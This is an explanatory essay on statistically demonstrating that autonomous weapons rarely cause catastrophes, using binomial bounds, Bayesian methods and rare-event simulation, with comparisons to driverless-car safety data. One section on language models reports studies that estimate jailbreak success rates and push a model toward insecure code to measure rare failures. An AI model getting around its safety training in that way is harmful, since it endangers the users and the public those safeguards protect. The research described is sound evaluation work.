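Suppose a weapon has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of completing *n* trials without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a weapon completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. A weapon with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing every trial without a failure. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n*. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure exclude rates above about 1 in 1,000 at 95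 percent confidence.

The formula gives about 284,000 trials for the fleet's tolerance. At 100 trials a day, that would take nearly eight years. If every trial used up a munition, testing would consume 28 times as many as the fleet will ever fire. Testers can save munitions by flying the sensors and software without a warhead and recording what the system would have attacked, but such trials leave out the final approach and the explosion.

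A confidence of 95 percent means that a weapon exactly at the limit would pass only one time in twenty. It does not mean that a weapon that passes has a 95 percent chance of being safe. A weapon safer than the limit requires can also easily fail. One with half the permitted catastrophe rate would have a 22 percent chance of getting through 284,000 trials without a catastrophe, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would have a 74 percent chance. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing therefore have to build a weapon with a catastrophe rate far below the limit.

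### When failures occur

If testers see *k* failures in *n* trials, the exact binomial bound is the value of *p* for which the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5 percent:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *i* = *k*.

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials fail. When *k* = 0, the equation reduces to the one for a clean record.

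| Catastrophes seen | Approximate bound | Trials needed to meet the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 284,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 450,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 598,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 736,000 |

These bounds assume that testers chose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 284,000, see one catastrophe, and continue to 450,000 in the hope of seeing no more, a weapon exactly at the limit gets a second way to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent, and allowing another extension after a second catastrophe would raise it further. Testers also need to define a failure beforehand, since a developer who persuades them to discard one catastrophe as unrealistic avoids 166,000 more trials.

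### Trials that repeat one another

Simulated trials are usually variations on a smaller set of scenes. A team might build 300 scenes, such as a bus stopped beside a bridge, and run each with 100 variations in lighting, speed and viewing angle. If none of the 30,000 runs fails, the simple formula gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. But if the classifier recognises the bus in the first run, it will probably recognise it in most of the other 99, so those runs provide little new evidence.

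Statisticians describe this overlap with a *within-scene correlation*, which is 0 if runs of the same scene are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. With *m* runs per scene and a correlation of ρ (rho), the *effective sample size* is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

For a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of tests is 30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 30,000 / 10.9, or about 2,750. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

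Running more variations on the same 300 scenes would barely help, because even an unlimited number could not raise the effective sample above 300 / 0.1 = 3,000. To reach 284,000 with 100 variations per scene, the team would need about 31,000 different scenes.

The formula comes from survey sampling, where it describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide for rare failures. Testers also cannot measure the correlation between catastrophes if their record contains none. They can estimate it from more common errors, such as misidentifying single vehicles, or repeat the calculation with several assumed values. If the correlation were 0.5, the effective sample would be about 600 and the bound about 1 in 200. The formula also does not account for a flaw that all the scenes share, such as a simulator that makes every bus too clean.

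Real trials are also not fully independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides whether a driverless car should intervene to prevent an accident. They count each decision, rather than each sensor reading, as one observation, and still regard independence as approximate at best, because one decision can affect the next. By the same reasoning, a thousand video frames from one approach to a target count as one trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption of independence and let the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

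### Testing by terrain, weather and civilian activity

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) states that test cases have to be statistically representative of the inputs a program will receive in use. If 99 percent of the 284,000 clean trials took place in empty desert and 1 percent in towns, only 2,840 trials provide evidence about towns. The upper bound on the failure rate there is about 1 in 950, a hundred times the tolerance, and a commander who moves the fleet into a town has no tighter bound to rely on.

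*Stratified testing* deals with this by dividing the operating conditions into groups, called strata, and running a chosen number of trials in each. Testers might divide them by terrain (desert, farmland or town), weather (clear, haze or snow) and civilian activity (none, ordinary or crowded). Salako and Muhammad use much narrower groups for driverless cars, such as one software version driving on dry city streets in daylight, at junctions with traffic lights and within a small range of speeds.

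The overall failure rate is the average of the rates in the strata, weighted by how often the weapon will be used in each:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

where *w*₁ is the share of engagements in the first stratum and *p*₁ is the catastrophe rate there. If the authority wants the tolerance to hold separately in all 27 combinations of terrain, weather and activity, testers need 27 × 284,000 trials, or nearly 7.7 million.

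An authority that limits only the average catastrophe rate across all engagements can rely on far fewer trials. One explosion can directly kill ten civilians only if at least ten are within its reach. Suppose this is true of one engagement in 100. Then the fleet meets its tolerance if the catastrophe rate in those crowded engagements is below about 1.05 in 1,000, which testers can show with 2,840 independent crowded trials in which no catastrophe occurs.

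The saving depends on only one engagement in 100 taking place near a crowd. If refugees fill the roads and the share rises to one in ten, the fleet's catastrophe rate could be ten times the limit, even though the software and test results are the same. The people in those crowds also face a risk of up to about 1 in 950 each time the weapon attacks near them, which a separate limit for each kind of place would forbid. Under either policy, testers should probably concentrate on crowded scenes, because that is where the catastrophes are, but they should report the bound for each kind of place as well as the weighted average.

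### The classic limits

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested learned weapons. Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours means about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Over the life of a fleet, the illustrative tolerance for the weapons is therefore about as strict as aviation's, but the aviation risk is spread over far more use.

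In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours before its first failure. Testing would therefore take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

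Repairing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement is unlikely to save enough time, because the most common faults appear first and each repair tends to improve the program less than the one before. Butler and Finelli fitted this kind of trend to data from an experimental program and found that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

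Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule for clean records. If testers begin with no opinion about a program and it runs for *t* hours without failing, it has a one-half chance of running another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 are about even, which gives little assurance about a billion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

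Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing time falls from a million years to 16 days. A weapon that makes 10,000 attacks in its service life is much closer to this case than a flight computer that makes ten decisions a second. A computer could run 284,000 simulated engagements, and some methods need fewer. For weapons, then, the main difficulty is making the trials varied and realistic enough.

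The best-known calculation of this kind, in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the formula for a clean record, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

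*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises these and similar mileage estimates because they use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not apply to the estimate of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. It hardly matters for the estimate of 8.8 billion miles, which is based on an assumed total of about 96 deaths.

### What driverless cars have added

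Ten years later, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has almost driven that distance. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The company still has too few miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

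By Kalra and Paddock's formula, even if no one had died in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate they used. But at least one person has died. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports from federal records that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. If that were the only death in Waymo's whole record, the bound would be about 1.7. Waymo can say much more about injuries because Americans report about 70 of them for every road death.

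Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million of Waymo's miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This is good evidence that the cars crash less in the places where they operate. But despite the lower overall rate, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, Clubic reports. Waymo's operating areas also have almost no snow, and Waymo's own comparison excludes motorways and does not adjust for the time of day, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*.

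The institute's president, David Harkey, has warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such overall figures can make unusual cases seem less important. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports both criticisms.

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, sorted California's 2023 driverless-car crashes by cause in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026). In half, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind after it had possibly braked for an obstacle that was not there. In a third, the car responded poorly to unexpected behavior by another road user. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated neither kind of crash and learned of them only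 on real roads. She concludes that armies that test weapons only in simulation may never find comparable failures. Her percentages are shares of all crashes, so they are compatible with Waymo's low crash rate, and they are a convincing reason to use physical test ranges.

### Why weapons are harder to assess than cars

Waymo added 50 million miles to its record in three months, whereas the weapon fleet will carry out only 10,000 engagements in its whole life. If every engagement passed without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate would be about 3 in 10,000 per engagement, still 28 times the tolerance. Experience in use can expose a bad weapon, but for a fleet of this size it can never confirm that the weapon met its limit.

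Driverless cars also encounter buses, cyclists and roadworks every day, and their operators can learn from minor mistakes. In May 2026 Waymo paused its motorway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no such incident involving its cars in Phoenix. A munition spends peacetime in storage, and although an army can fly its sensors over ordinary roads, it will not see how people drive when fleeing a bombardment. Driverless-car companies must report crashes to the federal government, but armies often do not know whom they have killed, as the video assessments in Afghanistan showed.

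Random testing estimates how often a failure will occur if the inputs arrive by chance. Unlike other drivers around a self-driving car, an enemy may try to make the weapon misidentify them, and the measured rate no longer applies once enemy soldiers can trigger the failure deliberately. A test can include a team that plays the enemy, but its results only show how hard that team found it to fool the weapon. They don't give the probability that a real enemy will fool it.

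Cummings adds that driverless cars still depend on people who help them remotely, so their record reflects the software and those people together. Many weapons move too fast for people to help them remotely.

### Using what testers knew beforehand

The bounds so far use only the trial results. Testers usually know more, for example from inspecting the design or from experience with similar systems. *Bayesian inference* combines such knowledge with test results. It starts from a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before testing, and revises them after each trial. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody can justify all those numbers. When failures are very rare, the choice of prior can determine the result.

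In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the few prior beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for driverless cars that can be applied directly to the weapon.

Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident before testing that the weapon's catastrophe rate is no higher than *g*, which is one hundredth of the tolerance *p*. After a clean record, the most pessimistic prior that fits this statement has a 90 percent chance that the rate is exactly *g* and a 10 percent chance that it is just above *p*. After *n* clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the weapon meets the tolerance is at least

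0.9(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − *g*)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Each trial without a failure slightly raises the assessor's confidence that the weapon is the better one. That confidence reaches 95 percent after about 72,000 such trials, a quarter of the 284,000 needed without prior knowledge. An assessor who started with only 10 percent confidence would need about 493,000. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars, which needed 69 million miles without a death if the assessor started out confident and 476 million if the assessor started out doubtful, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

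A fair criticism is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. If the assessor starts with 95 percent confidence instead of 90, the formula requires no trials. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) acknowledges that for extremely reliable systems, the other evidence would have to support very strong prior beliefs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's developers could justify such beliefs with a simple backup system, free of machine learning, that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify a similar backup that keeps a weapon inside its permitted area, but it would not stop the weapon from mistaking a bus in that area for a troop carrier.

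A good track record can also give confidence, but it has to be long. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor who starts with no opinion about a development method. If the last *n* products made with it all met their target, the next one will too with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90 percent, the developers would need eight earlier weapons similar to the new one, each shown to have met the same very low catastrophe rate, and no armed force has published such evidence for even one.

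The method is still useful because it makes the assumption explicit. An authority can calculate how many trials each level of prior confidence requires and ask what evidence supports the level the developer chose. It should also repeat the calculation for any other measure it limits, such as average deaths. Zhao and colleagues warn that the most pessimistic prior for one measure can be too optimistic for another.

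If a failure occurs during testing, a confident assessor can need more trials than the ordinary bound requires. If one catastrophe occurs and the assessor will say only that the true rate is at least one in a billion, the weapon with the 90 percent prior needs about 950,000 trials in total, more than twice the 450,000 that the ordinary bound requires. Because the assessor has not ruled out that a good weapon almost never fails, a single failure is strong evidence that this weapon is a bad one.

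Salako and Muhammad found that counting failures without recording their type can also support a more optimistic claim than a detailed record would. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can regain 95 percent confidence after enough trials without another. An assessor with the same prior beliefs who also knows whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger may never regain it, because those beliefs allow that a good system practically never fails in that way. Weapons testers should at least record whether each failure was a misidentification, a malfunction or harm to people near a lawful target.

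### After a software update

All this evidence concerns one version of the software. Repairing a fault may introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The danger is greater with a learned model, because retraining it on pictures of buses can also change how it responds to tractors.

Testers can still count the earlier trials, but how much they count depends on how confident the testers are that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven its 69 million miles without a death and then received a major update. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further testing. At 99 percent confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version did, because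 the strong prior belief was about the original and only a weaker belief carries over. The same figures apply if an unchanged car moves to a new city, depending on how confident the assessor is that the city is no more dangerous.

For the weapon, the same calculation adds about 20,000 failure-free trials at 99 percent confidence and about 183,000 at 80 percent. An army that retrains its weapons every month to keep up with enemy camouflage would have to run that many independent trials every month or use software it has not shown to meet the failure-rate limit.

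## Using simulation to find rare failures and estimate their probability

A simulator generates artificial engagements, with their own terrain, weather, vehicles and people, and feeds the resulting sensor images to the weapon's real software. Testers can run millions of engagements without firing anything, and they can steer the runs towards situations likely to end in catastrophe. Steering can help them find failures and estimate how often failures will occur, but even a search that finds failures very well does not give their probability.

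### Finding failures without a probability

*Falsification* searches for any scenario in which a system breaks a rule. An optimiser changes a scene in small steps, for example by moving a bus, lowering the sun or adding dust, and keeps the changes that bring the weapon closer to attacking the bus. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure, using software that learns by trial and reward. Engineers can then repair the faults before anyone is hurt.

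The number of failures a search finds doesn't measure how likely a weapon is to fail, because it depends heavily on how long the search ran and where it looked. Suppose a search finds 500 failing scenes for one weapon and three for another. The 500 scenes all combine dense fog, a damaged sensor and a bus parked sideways, which might happen once in ten million engagements. The other three show ordinary buses at dusk, which are much more common, so the second weapon is far more dangerous. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, object to falsification, the search for failing scenes, because it doesn't account for how likely an event is. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. Common falsification tools usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures, according to Dietrich, Krasowski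 and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*.

A search can still show that a weapon is too dangerous if evaluators know how often the failing scene occurs. If the weapon always attacks a crowded bus seen through dust, and such buses appear in one engagement in 20,000, the catastrophe rate is at least 5 in 100,000, nearly five times the tolerance in the running example. But a list of known failures cannot show that the rate is below the tolerance, because it omits any undiscovered failures.

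### Plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate a probability is *plain sampling*, also called Monte Carlo sampling. The simulator draws each engagement at random, in the proportions expected in use, and testers divide the number of catastrophes by the number of runs. With a catastrophe rate of *p* and *N* independent runs, the typical relative error is

√((1 − *p*) / (*Np*)).

If *p* is 1 in 100,000, ten million runs produce about 100 catastrophes, which is enough to estimate *p* with a relative error of 10 percent. Showing that the weapon meets its tolerance would take only 284,000 clean trials, because they only put an upper limit on the rate. At one minute per run, ten million runs would take one computer 19 years, or a thousand computers a week.

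An armed force could do that once, but it would have to repeat it after every software update. Realistic images also slow the runs. In O'Kelly and colleagues' driving simulator, runs took about 15 times as long when the software used camera images.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws dangerous scenes more often than they would occur in use and then corrects for it. If *p*₀(*x*) is the probability of scene *x* in use and *q*(*x*) is the probability with which the simulator draws it, a run of that scene has the weight

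*w*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) / *q*(*x*),

and the estimated catastrophe rate is

(1/*N*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *I*(*x*ᵢ),

where *I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if run *i* ends in a catastrophe and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a crowded bus is within reach in one engagement in 1,000, and the weapon attacks it in one of every 100 such engagements. The catastrophe rate is then 1 in 100,000. If testers put a bus in half of the simulated engagements, it appears 500 times as often as in reality, so each run with a bus gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 runs they would see about 50 catastrophes and estimate the rate as 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The relative error is about 14 percent. Plain sampling would need five million runs to be as precise.

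The ideal simulator would generate only catastrophes, in the same proportions as they occur in use. Every run would then have the same weight, so a single run would give the exact probability of a catastrophe. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that nobody can build this simulator, because building it requires already knowing that probability.

Suppose the weapon also attacks trailers full of farm workers, which causes another two catastrophes per 100,000 engagements, so the true rate is 3 in 100,000. The testers didn't think of trailers, so the simulator includes them only in the half of the runs without a bus, and there only as often as they occur in use. There is about a 90 percent chance that 10,000 runs produce no trailer catastrophe. The testers then report about 1 in 100,000, a third of the true rate, and still calculate an error of 14 percent, because the calculation uses only the failures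 they saw. If one trailer catastrophe does occur, it has a weight of nearly 2, and the estimate jumps to about 21 in 100,000, seven times the true rate. Any single estimate is therefore badly wrong, even though the method is right on average.

Looking at how evenly the weights are spread, a common check on importance sampling, would not help here because the 50 bus catastrophes all have the same weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that such diagnostics can look good even when the sample has missed important groups of failures.

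### An upper bound that allows for unseen failures

Dietrich and colleagues deal with unseen failures by limiting the weights. They draw a share α of the runs from scenes they suspect are dangerous and the rest in the ordinary proportions, so no weight can exceed 1 / (1 − α). With a probability of at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is then no higher than

*p̂* + √(2*V* ln(2/β) / *N*) + 7*W* ln(2/β) / (3(*N* − 1)).

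Here *p̂* is the importance-sampling estimate, *V* is the variance of the weighted results and *W* is the largest possible weight. The last term remains even if no failure occurs in the sample.

In the trailer example, 10,000 runs with a largest weight of about 2 give a 95 percent bound of roughly 1 in 580. That bound is true of the weapon, unlike "1 in 100,000, give or take 14 percent", but it is far too loose to be useful. The same number of plain runs without a catastrophe would give a tighter bound, about 1 in 3,300. However well testers chose the dangerous scenes, they would need at least 820,000 runs to bring the last term alone below the fleet's tolerance, nearly three times as many as a clean record requires.

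The formula does better when failures are more common. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated car braking behind another car, with a true failure rate of about 0.85 percent. Their bound approached that rate much faster than the ordinary binomial bound. They also simulated a small four-rotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights and failed about 1.37 percent of the time. With a million runs, their bound was 1.38 percent and the ordinary one was 1.43 percent. The software that learned where the drone would fail missed some failures, but the runs drawn in ordinary proportions still covered them. Both failure rates were roughly a thousand times the weapon's tolerance, so these tests are weak evidence that the method would need fewer runs for a weapon.

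### The cross-entropy method

Testers seldom know beforehand which scenes to draw more often. The *cross-entropy method* finds them in rounds, using a score for how close each run came to failure. In each round, the simulator draws a few thousand scenes, and the software picks, say, the worst 1 percent. It then changes the sampling distribution so that similar scenes come up more often, using importance weights to make scenes that are likely in use count more than very unlikely ones. After enough rounds, many runs end in failure. Testers then draw a fresh set of runs from the final distribution and calculate the weighted estimate of the failure probability.

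O'Kelly and colleagues applied this to self-driving software on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California, about 2 kilometres long. A model trained on videos of real traffic controlled five other vehicles on the road. They scored each run by its shortest time to a collision and estimated how often the score fell below various thresholds.

For driving software that used camera images, the cross-entropy method produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling, but the gain in accuracy was smaller. For the rarest event in that test, 50,000 runs with the cross-entropy method gave an estimated probability of 5.9 in 100,000, with a standard error of 1.8 in 100,000. The same number of plain runs gave 11.3 in 100,000, with a standard error of 4.6 in 100,000. For the most common event, the cross-entropy estimate had a slightly larger error than the plain one.

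These comparisons also leave out the runs that the method used for learning. The camera-based test needed only 20,000, so the method still did better than plain sampling for the rarest event. But in a test on simpler software, which served partly to tune the method, learning took 500,000 runs and the estimate another 100,000. The standard error for the rarest event was 8.9 in a million. By the formula for plain sampling, 600,000 ordinary runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5 in a million.

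The search also depends on what the score measures. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car, so a scrape along the side scored as more dangerous than a collision at the front or rear. Many of the dangerous runs they found were therefore sideswipes. A weapon's testers could make a similar mistake by scoring runs by how confidently the classifier mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The search would find many misidentified buses but might never test a correctly identified military lorry parked beside civilians queuing for bread.

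### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. For the weapon, it could work like this:

1. The simulator draws 2,000 engagements in the proportions expected in use, and testers score how close each came to a catastrophe.
2. They keep the worst 200. The lowest score among these becomes the threshold for the stage, and the chance of passing it is about 0.1.
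3. The simulator makes small changes to the engagements they kept, such as moving a bus or dimming the light. It accepts only changes that stay above the threshold and respect how often such scenes occur in use, until there are 2,000 engagements again.
4. Testers repeat the selection with higher thresholds until they reach actual catastrophes.

If *F*₁ is the event of passing the lowest threshold, *F*₂ the next, and so on up to an actual catastrophe *F*₅, the catastrophe rate is

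*p* = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ | *F*₁) × … × P(*F*₅ | *F*₄).

If a simulation splits a rare failure into five stages, each with a probability of 0.1, the failure has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With 2,000 runs per stage, the estimate takes about 10,000 runs. The squared relative error of each stage is 0.9 / (0.1 × 2,000) = 0.0045. If the runs are independent, the squared errors of the five stages add up to 0.0225, for a relative error of 15 percent. Plain sampling would need about 4.4 million runs for the same accuracy.

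But the runs after the initial stage are not independent, because the simulator made them by altering a few earlier ones. If 2,000 related runs provide only as much information as 500 independent ones, each of the last four stages contributes 0.018 instead of 0.0045, and the relative error rises to 28 percent. All 2,000 engagements may also descend from the same few bus scenes. In that case the simulator will never produce a scene with a trailer, and the calculated error will not account for the omission.

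Engineers have used subset simulation for more than two decades to estimate how likely structures are to fail. Sinha, O'Kelly, Tedrake and Duchi developed a related method with intermediate steps in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), and applied it to driving, among other things. All such methods need a score that rises steadily as a run gets closer to failure, which a weapon may not provide. For example, if a classifier gives a bus a low military score from every angle but one, nothing guides the intermediate steps towards that angle.

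A badly set threshold can also distort the result, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *SCARCE* with a classifier of handwritten digits. They made a million altered versions of each image and found that the classifier changed its answer 4.0 times in 1,000 on average. Traditional subset simulation estimated 9.6 in 1,000 because its threshold counted too many harmless runs as failures. SCARCE uses a score learned from examples of failures and successes, and its estimates were within about 1 percent of the true average. At this failure rate, though, plain sampling takes little computation, which is why the researchers could use it to check the estimates.

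SCARCE also has a mathematical guarantee, but it only limits overestimates. Under its assumptions, there is a 95 percent chance that the estimate is less than 20 times the true value. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the estimate could be too low, which is the more important error because it could lead an authority to field a dangerous weapon.

### Rare failures of language models

Some military systems, reportedly including Maven, contain language models. A language model usually picks each word at random according to probabilities it calculates, so it can handle the same request safely thousands of times and then fail. In 2026, researchers published several ways of estimating how often such failures occur, but none of the studies tested a weapon.

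Wang and colleagues applied SCARCE to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Their estimates differed from the reference values by an average of 2.6 percent, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28 percent, so the agreement was partly luck. The jailbreaks succeeded in 5 to 25 percent of attempts, so they were not rare in the experiment. The researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of hostile users, such as one in 1,000. When they tried a different style of attack, the error rose to about 42 percent until they recalibrated the method with examples of that attack, which an army facing a new enemy trick would not have.

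Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) ran a more direct test in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, to write secure code. Their method, ALE, compares the model's word probabilities before and after this training, then pushes them in the opposite direction until insecure code becomes common. It uses 1,024 checked outputs to calculate how fast the failure rate changes with the size of the push, then extrapolates back to the model without the push. It also makes an importance-sampling estimate from the same outputs.

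The researchers compared 41 of these extrapolated rates with direct counts, which could take hundreds of thousands of runs each. The rates were as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of the 41 were within a factor of three of the direct count. Importance sampling was often more accurate, but it failed badly when the pushed model did not produce the same kinds of failure as the real one. The table shows five of the harder cases, in which the model had to write whole functions. Coverage is the share of the real model's failures that also appeared in the pushed model's output, and an estimate of 1 would match the direct count.

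| Coverage | ALE's extrapolation ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

These results closely match the trailer example. In one case with no coverage, importance sampling gave about one seventy-fifth of the counted rate, and the upper end of its 95 percent interval was only one fiftieth of that rate. In the other such case, the estimate was 11 times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate coverage only because they had the direct counts, which testers of a rarer failure would not have. Comparing the two estimates is still useful, since a large gap shows that something is wrong. But at 12 percent coverage both were far too low, so rough agreement would be only weak evidence that they were right.

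ALE also needs two versions of the model, one from before and one from after the training that made the failure rarer. A developer who had retrained a weapon to stop attacking buses would have both. But ALE works on word probabilities, so someone would have to adapt it to an image classifier and test it again.

Yang and colleagues estimated much rarer events with a method called Iterative Unalignment. It trains a copy of the language model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original, and then uses importance sampling to estimate how often the original would produce it. They tried the method on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were a particular word appearing in a short text, so the researchers could calculate accurate reference values from the models' own word probabilities.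 They did not test the method on real safety failures.

For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method, including training the copy, needed less than one eight-hundredth of the computing that plain sampling did. The saving was much smaller for more common events. When the event was a text containing three particular words in order, plain sampling took only 1.4 times as much computing as the method at a probability of 3 in 100,000, and less than the method at 1 in 10,000. The weapon's tolerance is near the probability at which such methods start to need less computing than plain sampling.

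The estimates were also rough. With 128 runs after training, 95 percent of the estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value. If estimates for a weapon were equally rough, testers would need one below about 1 in 1.4 million to be fairly confident of meeting a tolerance of 1 in 95,000.

### When the simulator is wrong

All of these methods estimate how often the weapon fails in the simulator. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probability is meaningful only to the extent that their model of the road and the other drivers is accurate. In the bus example, the catastrophe rate is the share of engagements with a crowded bus in reach, multiplied by the chance that the weapon attacks it. In the simulator, these are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. But buses may be three times as common near the front, because families are fleeing, and the classifier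 may misidentify real buses, covered in mud and luggage, three times as often as simulated ones. If both are true, the real catastrophe rate is nine times the estimate. Ten times as many runs would reduce the sampling error from 14 percent to about 4.5 percent, but the estimate would still be too low by a factor of nine.

Civilian behaviour is especially hard to simulate. O'Kelly and colleagues could use videos of an ordinary motorway to learn how people drive, but few armies have comparable records of how people move under attack. A simulator in which everyone runs from an explosion would not have predicted that staff in Minab would take children into the prayer room. Sampling methods also cannot find failures involving ambulances if the simulator doesn't include them.

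Testers also can't measure how often an enemy will use deception, so reporting a separate catastrophe rate for each tactic is more informative than reporting an average. Suppose the rate is 1 in 200,000 without decoys and 1 in 500 with them. If the enemy uses decoys in 1 percent of engagements, the overall rate is about 2.5 in 100,000, more than twice the tolerance. If it uses them in 10 percent, the rate is about 20 in 100,000. An authority that sees only the average can't tell how much it depends on a guess about the enemy's tactics.

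A poor simulator can still help find faults. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their search can identify dangerous scenes even when the traffic model is not completely accurate. This seems right, since engineers can check the scenes it finds. When nobody knows much about the operating conditions, simulation is probably more useful for finding faults than for estimating probabilities.

### Checking the simulator with field trials

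Field trials can test the simulator on more common events, though they cannot directly confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000. Subset simulation defines these more common events with its intermediate thresholds. If the simulator is right, about one engagement in 100 should pass the second of the five thresholds. In 2,000 independent field trials with inert munitions, testers should then see about 20 such engagements, and between 12 and 29 about 95 percent of the time. If they see 60, the simulator underestimates the frequency of these engagements by about a factor of three.

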